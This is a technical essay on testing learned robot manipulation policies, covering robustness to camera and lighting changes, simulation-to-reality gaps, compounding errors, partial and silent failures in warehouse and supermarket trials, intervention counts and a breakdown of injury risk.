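Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable for the camera. They moved it to as much as twice its normal distance and swung it widely around the scene. A knock at a real site is more like their third camera change, a turn of 2 to 10 degrees. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of each type of camera change on π0.5, a successor to π0, after training with a fixed camera. Turning the camera a few degrees halved the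 success rate, from 91.1% of trials with the camera in its usual place to 45.7%. The rate was 13.2% with the camera moved around the scene and 1.1% with it at a different distance. The researchers had switched off the wrist camera, so a normal setup should do better.

Fei and colleagues applied six of the changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition, and consistently found fewer successes than they would expect if the changes acted independently. Testing dim light and a moved camera separately would therefore underestimate the loss when both occur together.

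### What has improved since 2025

The newer models do much better. Across the six changes other than wording, the best of the ten 2025 models averaged about 70% success, while the best 2026 model, π0.5, averaged 85.31%, which is about half as many failures. The six newer models averaged 95.42% under changed light, so light is nearly a solved problem for these models on these simulated tasks.

Moving the camera and changing the starting pose still give the lowest average success rates, at 58.26% and 60.35%. These averages change little when counting only the three models whose tests fully followed the official procedure. The weak point also varies by model. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 38.40% of trials from a different starting pose, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in 40.22% with a moved camera. π0.5 had no score that low; its lowest was 70.63%, with a moved camera.

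Ordinary success rates are a poor guide to these differences. All six models scored between 96.52% and 98.10% on the unchanged tasks, but between 70.69% and 85.31% under the changes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest score on the unchanged tasks but came fifth of six under the changes. The effect of rewording instructions is also less certain than the table suggests. On a separate set of tasks with paraphrased instructions, the same models averaged about 71% instead of 84%, and one fell to 51.16%.

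The "industrial" in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* refers to systems that companies have released, and none of the tasks come from factories. The benchmark left out models that run only on a company's own servers. The more recent *RoboPRO* (November 2026) still describes policies with near-perfect scores whose performance drops sharply after modest changes to the camera, light, wording or objects.

### The same success rate from different trials

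*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared strictly paired trials to find effects that averages can hide. The researchers tested GR00T N1.5, an older NVIDIA model, in simulated kitchens. From 16 candidate tasks, they kept the four in which the model succeeded at least 12 times out of 20 under normal conditions: pre-soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. Each task had 20 starting situations, and the model attempted each situation 13 times, once unchanged and once under each of 12 changes, for a total of 1,040 trials. Paired trials were identical except for the change, and even the policy's random numbers were the same. The researchers set the severity levels before running any policy.

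Under normal conditions, the model succeeded in 59 of 80 trials (73.8%).

| Change | Level | Drop (points) | Successes lost | Successes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 80% of normal | 1.2 | 7 | 6 |
| | 60% | −2.5 | 5 | 7 |
| | 40% | 2.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Scene camera turned | Up to 2° | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| | Up to 6° | 18.8 | 21 | 6 |
| | Up to 10° | 13.8 | 18 | 7 |
| Robot's base moved | Typically 2 cm and 2° | 7.5 | 14 | 8 |
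| | Typically 5 cm and 5° | 15.0 | 19 | 7 |
| | Typically 10 cm and 10° | 26.3 | 24 | 3 |
| Blur | Mild | 18.8 | 22 | 7 |
| | Medium | 51.3 | 44 | 3 |
| | Strong | 73.8 | 59 | 0 |

The smallest camera turn had no effect on the success rate, yet 8 of the 80 outcomes flipped: four successes became failures and four failures became successes. The drop depends only on the difference between the two:

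drop = (successes lost − successes gained) ÷ number of pairs

About one trial in ten was probably so close between success and failure that any small difference could decide it, so the four gains do not show that turning a camera helps. For the same reason, a robot that has once put a bowl away from a given starting position may fail from the same position after a change nobody would notice.

Pairing also makes the result more precise. With outcomes that differ in eight of 80 pairs, the margin of error around zero is about 7 percentage points. Two unpaired groups of 80 trials would have given a margin of nearly 14 points.

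Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees and mildly blurring the image each lowered the success rate by 18.8 points. The simulator tracked two or three milestones in each task, such as an object reaching its container. Of the 21 trials that failed only after the camera was turned, 4 (19.0%) failed before the first milestone, compared with 8 of 22 (36.4%) for mild blur. This difference is small enough that it could be chance. Strong blur clearly caused early failures, since all 59 trials that had succeeded without it failed before the first milestone.

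More severe changes did not always reduce performance more. The 10-degree camera limit reduced it less than the 6-degree one, though the difference was only four trials. The effect also varied by task, with the largest shift of the base reducing performance by 55 points in rinsing the sink and 5 in pre-soaking the pan. A buyer should therefore test the site's own task at several levels and not assume that a policy that passes at 10 degrees will also pass at 6.

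These results cover one model on four tasks it could already do. Two other models succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 normal trials, so a change in conditions could not measurably lower their success rates. The tests that turned a camera did not change the wrist camera's view, so they were milder than a fault that affects both cameras.

### Dimming a real room

Cowling's lighting experiment, mentioned earlier, seems to show a very robust set of policies. Four policies trained on the same 50 demonstrations had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Each made ten attempts in normal light and ten in low light, from the same ten ball positions. The light on the bench fell 11.5-fold, and successes fell from 20 out of 40 to 19.

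Automatic exposure probably compensated for most of the change in lighting, since the camera images darkened far less than the room did. No policy was tested on truly dark images, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the policies would perform on them. Repeating the test with exposure locked would have shown whether automatic exposure was the cause, but Cowling did not do this. For a buyer, the best test uses the camera settings the robot will have on site, because the buyer needs to know how the camera and policy perform together. Locking the exposure is useful to a developer who wants to evaluate the policy alone.

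The measured change of −2.5 points also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from −23 to +19. When a policy succeeds about half the time, comparing two groups of 40 trials gives a margin of error of about 22 points either way, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 770 trials per group. Cowling estimates a 2.4% probability that the true average drop is 20 points or more, and a 19% probability that it is 10 points or more. Results for single policies are much less precise, with intervals of roughly 40 points either way. The two light levels were also tested on different days, and one person, who knew the light level, scored every trial.

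The operator accidentally ran one block of ten low-light trials twice, ten minutes apart, with the same policy, and the results show how much of this is chance. The policy succeeded in seven of the ten trials both times, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions. If position made no difference, two blocks with seven successes each would match at 5.8 positions on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Over the whole experiment, position did seem to matter somewhat, since paired outcomes agreed in 29 of 40 cases, compared with 23.6 expected by chance. Pairing trials on a physical robot therefore improves precision less than it does in *RoboCasa-Shift*, where repeating a trial with the same random numbers gave the same movements.

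Other tests on physical robots found large effects from lighting. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, trained a two-armed robot under standard light and ran each of three tasks 12 times per condition. Their best policy's average success rate fell from 81% to 51% when they added a lamp that cast shadows over the work area, and to 43% when they dimmed the usual lights. The lamp barely affected soap dispensing but halved the success rate for folding shorts. Automatic exposure can correct overall brightness, but it can't remove a shadow across half the table. Adding two objects to the scene cut the average to 53%.

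### What simulated tests miss

Most of the large studies above took place in simulation, because thousands of physical trials would take months. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists what simulators simplify or leave out. Simulated objects are usually rigid, and friction follows simple rules, so a grasp that holds in simulation can slip on a real cup. Real motors respond late, parts wear, and a battery delivers less power as it drains. Camera noise varies with movement and temperature, and lenses flare. Messages between a robot's computers can arrive late or get lost. People in simulations follow preset paths, and a reset can put every object back exactly where it was, which doesn't happen in a real home.

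Simulation can exaggerate a problem as well as hide one. For example, a simulator that dims a lamp usually darkens the image directly, whereas a real camera's automatic exposure may correct most of the change before the policy receives the image.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a given policy performs in each. A crude simulator can still predict success rates well if the policy is insensitive to the simulator's errors. The performance gap is the one that matters for an acceptance decision, and measuring it requires matched physical trials.

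Several recent comparisons of simulated and physical results look encouraging. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results for picking up objects and 752 physical trials, with weaker evidence for opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.96 for general handling tasks, and 0.84 overall. But a correlation shows only that the two scores rise and fall together, so a simulator that always scored policies 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in 12 matched conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 physical trials in each. The simulator ranked the policies correctly but did not predict how unsafe they were.

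Predicting the effect of a particular change is harder. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five models in three simulators and on a physical arm, with 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 physical ones. For changes in light, blur and contrast, the agreement between simulated and real rankings ran from 0.0, which is no better than chance, to 0.7. On the physical arm, where the researchers did not move the camera, unfamiliar objects lowered performance the most, followed by a changed layout, and then by changes in light, blur and contrast. In one simulator, a changed layout had the largest effect. The order on the physical arm is uncertain because each combination of model, task and change had only five trials.

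Physical tests confirm that camera problems also affect robots outside simulation. In 200 trials for *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), two policies performed well under normal conditions but much worse under most visual disturbances, including contradictory views from two cameras. Delayed images greatly reduced both policies' performance in one task, but the effect varied between tasks.

Developers often train a model in the same simulated rooms they later use to test it, which can also inflate its score. π0.5 scored 96.52% on the unchanged LIBERO tasks, but a version trained only on data from physical robots scored 28.0% when Yang and colleagues tested it on 120 new simulated tasks. The new tasks may simply be harder, but a supplier's score means little until the buyer knows whether the training data included the test scenes. Simulation is most useful to a buyer for finding changes that might be serious,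 which then need trials on the actual robot.

### Would more varied training data help?

Some researchers expect these weaknesses to shrink as training data covers more places, objects and viewpoints, and good evidence supports this. *Physical AI* reviews the research and concludes that variety matters more than volume. In one study it cites, four people spent an afternoon collecting demonstrations in varied places, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in new surroundings with unfamiliar objects. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) separated the effects of variety and volume with robots in four countries. Data from more places kept improving navigation in new places, while more data from the same places soon stopped helping.

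Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, a far larger gain than for any other kind of change. With a different starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated the training data and the test conditions, so the camera result may be weak evidence of how the model handles viewpoints outside the range that software produced.

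Huang and colleagues give the best evidence that the training method matters too. They showed a policy the same moment from two camera positions and penalized it when its outputs for the two images differed. With identical data, the penalty raised success on tasks with a moved camera from 79.8% to 87.2%. When they paired images of different moments instead, success fell to 25.8%, so the gain came from matching the images correctly, not from extra smoothing.

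On a physical arm trained with three cameras, the policies with and without the penalty did about equally well from the training camera positions (79 and 80 successes out of 90). From three new camera positions, the ordinary policy succeeded 48 times out of 90 and the one with the penalty 67 times. Training on varied views alone therefore left a large gap, and the penalty closed more than half of it. The penalty did not help with every kind of camera movement. In a simulated test with training views raised by 8 degrees, it made the policy worse at 15 degrees.

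Other methods avoid retraining. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) adapts images from a new camera position while the robot is running, and in physical tests this restored success to about the level at the training position. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) demonstrates a policy that works while a person moves the camera by hand. The remaining failures mostly involved objects at the edge of the image, movements beyond the arm's reach, or the arm blocking the view, and more training images would do little to prevent the last two.

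Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) take the objection to relying on data further for skills in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained policies to turn a carrot and to move a banana, then tested them on turning the banana. π0.5 failed despite its large-scale pretraining, while their own model, which handles the object's location and the skill separately, usually succeeded. They argue that more data and larger models cannot practically fix the false links that policies learn between skills and objects. Their experiment used only two combinations of skill and object, so it shows that a better design helps when examples are few but doesn't test what happens with thousands of combinations.

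*Geometric Entropy* (2026) finds that more varied movement paths in the demonstrations help learning up to a point and then make it worse. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision as a largely separate problem. For example, a policy can recognise many new cups and still place each one a centimetre too far to the left.

Results from the policy that Sharma and colleagues tested under different lamps support both sides of the dispute. They had trained its vision system on 32,041 hours of video of people using their hands, plus 88 hours of robot data. It averaged 76% success over six tasks, against 43% for the best alternative, but it lost 30 points when they added a lamp. The video improved its general ability, but the demonstrations of the robot's own tasks all came from one lighting setup.

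Current evidence suggests that varying the training data is the best first way to make a robot robust to the factors varied, but it gives little reason to expect robustness to other changes. A buyer should ask which factors the supplier varied and over what range, then test beyond that range. If staff remount a camera by hand, for example, the test should cover positions the supplier never used, including one higher than any in the training data.

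## Recognising and counting partial failures

A success rate counts each trial as either a success or a failure. If the tester checks only whether the cup ends up on the shelf, an arm that knocks it over, takes a minute to pick it up and chips the rim gets the same score as one that places it at the first attempt. Intertek's claim that learned robots degrade before they stop is largely about clumsy attempts like this, so testing it requires recording how each trial went, not only whether it succeeded.

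### Why a learned robot carries on

A programmed arm often halts when something is wrong, for example when a sensor finds no part in the fixture. A learned policy has no such check unless engineers add one, and it calculates a movement from whatever image arrives, even if steam has fogged the lens. A confidence score may not help, because networks that classify images are often confidently wrong about inputs unlike their training data, as Sinha and colleagues point out.

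A wrong movement is often only slightly wrong. Small errors can compound, as Agia and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) both describe, but the robot senses its surroundings again every few movements and corrects many of them. These corrections can also hide the cause of the errors. If someone has knocked the scene camera two degrees out of position, the arm may start each reach in slightly the wrong direction until the wrist camera's images bring it back. The arm still gets the cup to the shelf, but a few seconds late. The success rate stays the same until the scene camera turns so far that the arm misses the area around the cup and the wrist camera captures nothing useful.

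Many robots also run several programs in sequence, so a plausible mistake in one becomes the input of the next. *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild* (Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a two-armed robot that the Toyota Research Institute built to collect groceries in an ordinary shop. One program mapped obstacles from camera images, using the robot's joint angles to leave out its arms, and a second planned paths around the obstacles. Both had passed all their separate tests, but the joint angles were occasionally slightly off. Part of an arm then stayed on the map as an obstacle, and the planning program could not find a path around it.

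In another case, the robot drove sideways to make a grasp easier, then had to turn its head to keep the item in view. This skewed the images and made the robot much more likely to misjudge the item. Each step was sensible by itself, so only a test of the whole robot could reveal the problem.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic result on compounding errors. Suppose that, in the situations the demonstrator encountered, a policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε. Suppose also that each step of the task has a cost between 0, for a step that goes well, and 1, for one that is wasted or harmful. Over T steps:

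expected extra cost ≤ T² × ε

One factor of T arises because the first mistake could happen at any of the T steps, so the chance of a mistake is at most T × ε. The other arises because, in the worst case, the robot never returns to a familiar situation and wastes every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Doubling the length of a task therefore quadruples the limit. If ε is one in 1,000, the limit is 10 wasted steps in a task of 100 steps and 40 in a task of 200.

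This is a worst case, but some problems do reach it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no learning method can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation.

The most useful further assumption is that the robot can recover. If a mistake never adds more than u wasted steps to the total, the limit falls to u × T × ε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. With u = 3, it is 0.3 wasted steps in a task of 100 steps and 0.6 in a task of 200. But here ε has to be the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, including the awkward ones. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, provides training data for those situations. The policy runs, a computer records where it ends up, and the demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation. Such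 data doesn't help with a mistake that nobody could undo, such as smashing a cup.

The result also assumes that an action is either the same as the demonstrator's or different. That suits a choice between left and right, but a robot arm's movements vary continuously, and a policy almost never reproduces one exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that in some tasks with continuous movements, error grows exponentially with task length, even though the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. For discrete choices, they credit *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) with showing that a suitable training method can sometimes eliminate the effect of task length.

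The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations do not distinguish well enough. A correction that steadies one destabilises the other, so whatever the policy learns is wrong for one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands led to larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller errors in the end.

The proof covers smooth policies that output one movement at a time, with at most simple random noise added. Many current policies fall outside it because they output several movements at once or draw them from a more complex distribution. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough groups of movements prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without the policy. An arm that receives target positions roughly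 meets this condition, because its motor controllers keep pulling it towards the target. For less stable systems, they recommend adding small random disturbances during the demonstrations so that the recordings include corrections.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives worst-case figures for how much action chunking limits error growth. Over H movements, error can grow as 2^H when a policy outputs movements one at a time, but at most as (k + 1)^(H/k) when it outputs accurate groups of k. For 16 movements in groups of eight, that is 81 instead of 65,536, ignoring constant factors. A policy that outputs single movements from delayed observations gets the same reduction. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for unstable systems, such as a robot balancing on two legs, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can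 rule out exponential error growth.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured whether small errors grow or shrink in 12 simulated arm tasks. Goyal altered one movement by about a trained policy's typical error, then tracked the deviation for up to 24 steps. The result was unclear for most starting points. For the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and letting the policy replan at every step rarely made a growing deviation shrink instead.

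Typical growth was modest, however. In the demonstrations for three of the tasks, the median rate was between 0.9% and 1.7% a step, which would enlarge a deviation by 24% to 50% over 24 steps. Growth was fastest at the start, so these rates cannot be projected over a long task. At least in these tasks, exponential theory is a much better description of how errors could grow than of how they usually do.

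### Steps and retries

A simpler calculation ignores how one error affects the next and treats a task as a chain of independent steps. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

If a task has 50 steps and each step succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.98^50). If the robot can retry any failed step once, and the second attempt also has a 98% chance, a step fails for good only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), and the whole task succeeds about 98% of the time (0.9996^50).

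But the robot can only retry a failure that it detects and that is still reversible. If half the failures meet both conditions, the task succeeds about 60% of the time, and if nine in ten do, about 89%. The second attempt also has to be independent of the first, and often it isn't, because whatever spoiled the first attempt is still there. If only half of retries succeed, the task success rate is again about 60%, even if the robot detects every failure.

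Retries also hide degradation. In the example with perfect detection, 98% of tasks succeed, but 64% of tasks include at least one failed step. Suppose a gripper pad wears and the success rate per step falls from 98% to 96%. Without retries, the task success rate would fall from 36% to 13%, an obvious drop. With retries, it falls only from 98% to 92%, while the average number of retries per task doubles from one to two. Counting retries therefore makes it easier to detect the wear early.

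A shopping run by Toyota's grocery robot could last 30 minutes and involve hundreds of actions. Bajracharya and colleagues calculate that if each action succeeded 99% of the time, a run of just 103 actions would have a completion rate below 35.7%, the rate the robot achieved in the last of six field tests. A run counted as complete if the robot visited all 20 items on its list, tried to pick them up and drove back, even if its basket was empty. It retrieved only 28.9% of the items on its lists, though some of the missing items were out of stock. The robot performed significantly better in the team's mock shop than in the real one. These tests are several years old, and the robot combined learned vision with programmed behaviour, but the same calculation applies to any long task.

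### 100,000 attempts in an Amazon warehouse

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) records in unusual detail the partial failures of a robot that puts goods into fabric shelving in an Amazon warehouse. Elastic bands across the front of each compartment keep the contents from falling out. One manipulator pulls the bands aside while a robot arm holds the new item between two small conveyor belts and feeds it in. If the compartment is too full, the arm first pushes the contents together with a thin metal plank. Learned models interpret the camera images, but engineers programmed the movements, so the record is only indirect evidence about policies that also learn the movements.

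Human observers classified the outcome of each of 100,000 consecutive attempts. An attempt counted as unproductive if the robot kept hold of the item and did no damage, so it could return the item to a rack and try again later.

| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | Average time | After pushing items aside | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 85.86% | 90.72% | 10.9 s | 66.67% | 13.7 s |
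| Unproductive | 9.31% | 5.68% | 18.2 s | 23.66% | 19.7 s |
| Defective | 4.83% | 3.60% | 10.2 s | 9.68% | 16.8 s |

In 3,767 of the defective attempts, an item fell to the floor (3.77% of all attempts), and 244 caused damage (0.24%). In the other 819 (0.82%), the observers noted faults such as an item sticking out of its compartment or bands that had not closed properly, which could cause trouble later when the shelving moved.

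Unproductive attempts mostly wasted time. They made up 9% of attempts but, based on the average durations in the table, about 15% of the time spent on attempts. Many happened because the plank could not get between the compartment wall and an item pressed against it. In others, the robot could not make as much room as the camera images had suggested. In one case, a blister pack partly hidden behind the compartment's lip caught on the other items and jammed them.

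Defective attempts are harder to spot. Those into free space took 10.2 seconds on average, slightly less than successful ones, so a supervisor watching only the timings would have missed them. Hudson and colleagues trace most drops to the same causes as unproductive attempts, except that the robot carried on without detecting the problem. A failure that the robot does not detect is called a silent failure. The robot judged insertions largely by force and gripper position, which worked poorly for soft or very thin items. For example, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the compartment, bent downwards and slid to the floor, but it was too soft to produce a clear change in force.

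More than a quarter of the damage happened when a dropped item hit the floor. Another 14% was to books during insertion, for example when pages caught on a neighbouring item and folded back. The gripper crushed lightweight boxes in 10% of cases, because it squeezed everything with the same force, and the plank damaged items already in the compartment in 6%.

The largest single cause of drops was bands that were not fully out of the way, which occurred in 4.8% of attempts. The robot could detect this but was set to go ahead anyway, because 60% of such attempts still succeeded and trying took only one to four more seconds. Sometimes a band then flung the item back out.

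The bands caused 19% of drops, or about 720. Roughly 15% of attempts with a band in the way ended with an item on the floor, compared with about 3% of other attempts. Roughly 2,900 attempts with a band in the way succeeded, about four for every item dropped. If the robot had given up each time, those 2,900 items would have gone back to the rack for another attempt, taking perhaps a minute of robot time per drop avoided. Going ahead made sense while the aim was to stow as many items per hour as possible, but it makes less sense once somebody has to pick up the dropped items. Hudson and colleagues say that the behaviour has to change as Amazon uses more of these robots, and describe work on a model that would decide when to abort.

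The same record can support different success rates. The rate per attempt is 86%. If every unproductive attempt led to another try with the same odds, about 95% of items would eventually end up on a shelf without a defect. Both figures are valid, but a buyer comparing two suppliers needs to know which one each supplier uses.

### A mock supermarket

Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark (2025), in *From Pixels to Shelf*, tested a shelf-stocking robot in a laboratory set up as a supermarket at night, with the lights on and no customers. Like Amazon's robot, it combined learned vision with programmed movement. It attempted 70 tasks totalling 724 operations, each moving one can or small box from a cart to a shelf.

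More than 98% of the operations succeeded, but only 61 of the 70 tasks (87%) did, because an average task had about ten operations and a single failure made the whole task fail. If failures were independent, a 98.3% success rate per operation would give about 84% per task. The actual rate was slightly higher because some failures occurred in the same task. Peron and colleagues suspect that delays on the wireless network held up the images.

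Eight of the nine failed tasks were partial failures, in which the robot carried on and left some items missing or misplaced. In the ninth, it lost sight of the printed marker it used to find its position, and a person had to step in. The causes of the partial failures are less clear. Peron and colleagues attribute them mainly to small placement errors, but they also say that most failed operations happened while the robot was picking items up, and that all of these picking failures came from misidentified products.

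The success rates also don't show how well the robot did the job. It needed gaps of about three centimetres between boxes, while shops usually leave about three millimetres, and it took 68 seconds per item, roughly ten times as long as a person. The test counted a sparsely filled shelf as a success, though a supermarket would probably consider the work unfinished.

### Runs that last an hour

In both the Amazon record and the supermarket test, the robot kept working after most failures. In a continuous run, the robot is meant to carry on after a failure. It repeats its task for a fixed time without a reset after each attempt, and the tester counts how often a person has to intervene. An intervention is help without which the robot could not have continued or would have done harm.

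In *Habilis-β* (2026), Tommoro Robotics tested its own VLA in one-hour runs. A humanoid robot took one object with each hand from bins of more than 100 jumbled objects and dropped both into an open box passing on a conveyor belt. The company measured the number of tasks completed per hour and the mean time between interventions, which is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions. It compared its model with π0.5, trained in two ways.

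| Model and training data | Tasks completed in an hour | Success rate | Time between interventions | Interventions in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, separate demonstrations | 19 | 19.6% | 46 s | 78 |
| π0.5, free play and repeated cycles | 79 | 67.5% | 95 s | 38 |
| Habilis-β | 124 | 82.7% | 137 s | 26 |

Ordinary demonstrations start from a tidy scene and stop at success, so they contain little about the untidy scene that one attempt leaves for the next. The same model completed four times as many tasks with training data from people who used the robot to move objects around freely, or who repeated the task many times without a reset. Tommoro's researchers also found in early experiments that models with high success rates in single trials could deteriorate quickly when they had to repeat the task.

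Even in the best result, a person has to step in about every two minutes. But this count depends partly on how an intervention is defined. Any attempt that ran over its time limit counted as one, because the operator then reset the robot, which might have recovered if left alone. Problems that the robot solved within the time limit were not counted.

In simulation, Tommoro compared two versions of its model, one of which had learned to move faster between objects. Their success rates were similar, at 76.8% for the slower version and 78.5% for the faster one. But the faster version completed 573 tasks an hour instead of 251, and the time between interventions was 39 seconds instead of 72. Its attendant would be nearly twice as busy, although each completed task would need slightly less help. A warehouse that pays by the item might prefer the faster version, while one with a single attendant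 for ten robots might not be able to use it.

Ranking policies by number of interventions can give a different order from ranking them by success rate. *Cortex 2.0* (Aida, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the company Sereact in which robots sorted screws into a toolbox, ten times per policy. π0.5 placed 40% of the screws correctly and needed 24 interventions, while Diffusion Policy, a smaller model, placed 20% correctly and needed 16.

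Sereact's own model, which predicts the results of possible movements before choosing one, needed no interventions in 46 trials across four tasks. That is a strong result, but with so few trials the true intervention rate could still be as high as about 6%. The other policies often got stuck after a missed grasp, repeating it until somebody stepped in. A retry that is not independent of the first attempt can turn a small failure into a deadlock, so a robot needs a limit on how often it repeats the same movement.

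### A scheme for recording outcomes

Seven outcomes cover most of what happens in these tests. The last two draw on Aida and colleagues' definitions of states that require a person. The figures are invented and show the same arm putting away 1,000 cups in its first week and its twelfth.

| Outcome | What happened | Week 1 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The arm put the cup away properly, at the first try and in normal time | 905 | 720 |
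| Recovered | It succeeded after at least one retry | 50 | 190 |
| Slow | It succeeded without a retry but went over the time limit | 15 | 50 |
| Incomplete | It gave up, registered the failure and went on to the next cup | 18 | 14 |
| Silent defect | It registered a success, but the cup was chipped, misplaced or close to falling | 8 | 20 |
| Deadlock | It kept moving or waiting without progress until a person stepped in | 3 | 4 |
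| Unrecoverable state | It collided with something, or changed the scene so that it could not continue | 1 | 2 |

The arm's own log would count the first three outcomes and the silent defects as successes. By that measure, its success rate rose from 97.8% to 98.0%, even though the share of cups it put away properly on the first try and in normal time fell from 90.5% to 72%, and silent defects more than doubled.

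The scheme works only if the tester sets some rules in advance. A proper placement needs a written definition, such as upright, undamaged and at least three centimetres from the edge of the shelf. The time limit could be twice the median time in the acceptance test. If a cup fits two descriptions, the more serious one should count, so a cup that the arm chips on its second try is a silent defect, not a recovery. The tester should also record the number of retries, the step at which something first went wrong, and how long any intervention took.

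Silent defects do not appear in the robot's log, so they need separate inspection. Amazon's system could label drops and unproductive attempts automatically by tracking items, but human observers had to record damage and the other faults. A buyer who cannot check everything should inspect a random sample. If 1% of placements are defective, 300 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one defect. A 50-attempt demonstration of Amazon's robot would have had only about a one-in-nine chance of including any damage. Some inspections should be done a day or so later, because a cup left near the edge of a shelf may not fall until someone opens the cupboard.

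The tester also has to choose what to count. Rates per attempt are best for comparing policies, rates per task show how often the customer gets a finished job, and interventions per hour determine how many staff the robots need. The tester can calculate all three from one log if it records every attempt, not just the last one for each cup.

### When failure is abrupt

Agia warns that learned policies can fail suddenly, which is a serious objection to the idea that they degrade first. The supermarket robot was working normally until it lost sight of its marker. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, strong blur made the model fail in every trial, so at that level of blur there was no series of slightly worse attempts to serve as a warning.

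Sudden failures can also come from errors that grow steadily. Suppose the gripper starts 1 millimetre off target, the error doubles every second, and the grasp works as long as the error stays below 20 millimetres. After three seconds the gripper is 8 millimetres off and the grasp would still work. Between four and five seconds the error passes the limit, and the gripper knocks the cup over. Somebody watching would see a normal reach followed by a sudden failure.

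A robot's performance is most likely to decline gradually when it can repeat a failed step, when its errors are small relative to the task's tolerance, and when the cause builds up slowly, like dirt on a lens. Shelf stocking, sorting and most work with unbreakable objects meet these conditions. A robot is more likely to fail abruptly when it depends on a single input, has to keep its balance, or cannot undo a step. For example, a screw that rolls off the table is immediately out of reach, and an elastic band can throw an item out of a compartment before the robot can react.

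Both patterns can occur in the same robot. Each drop in the Amazon warehouse was sudden, but if the mechanism that opens the bands wore out, the number of drops per day would rise gradually. Intertek's claim is more plausible for a robot's record over weeks than for any one attempt. A buyer can use trends in retries and drops to decide when to service the machine, but not to prevent the next drop. Before relying on these trends, the buyer should mark every step of the task where one mistake could not be undone, such as letting go of a glass above a stone floor.

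## Working out what a failure does in the laboratory and in use

Intertek claims that the same error does more harm in use than in the laboratory. Whether it does depends on who and what is within reach and how soon someone corrects the error. To test the claim at a particular site, a buyer has to split the risk into parts.

### The parts of the risk

For injuries, the calculation is:

injuries per day = errors per day × chance that someone is exposed × chance of injury if exposed

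The number of errors per day is the number of operations per day multiplied by the error rate. A person is exposed to a hazard if they enter a place where it can still hurt them. For example, somebody who walks through a kitchen an hour after a glass broke is exposed if nobody has removed the pieces. Whether they get hurt depends partly on whether they are wearing shoes.

The remaining part is severity, or how bad the injury is. Some risk assessments multiply by a severity score to get a single number, but then a thousand bruises can count the same as one death. It is safer to estimate severe injuries separately and set a stricter limit for them. The same calculation works for property, except that an object the robot drops is always exposed to the hazard.

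### What a laboratory changes

Robots make few errors in the laboratory partly because they perform few operations there. If a robot fails 1% of the time, a researcher who runs 50 trials a day sees one error every two days on average, while a warehouse arm that performs 5,000 operations a day makes about 50 errors a day.

Exposure is low because trained staff stand out of the arm's reach and nobody else walks through. Some robot makers now want to remove that separation. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes a robot that Agility Robotics designed to work close to people. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and warns that the safety standards are far from ready. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots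 in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that the standards lag behind the technology. A humanoid built for close work may well be less likely to injure a person it bumps into, but it will have many more chances to bump into someone than a caged one, so the overall risk of injury could be higher or lower.

Robots can also reduce workers' exposure to hazards. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if Amazon's stowing robots filled only the top rows of shelving, staff would no longer need step ladders. A fair estimate of a robot's risk should subtract the injuries it prevents.

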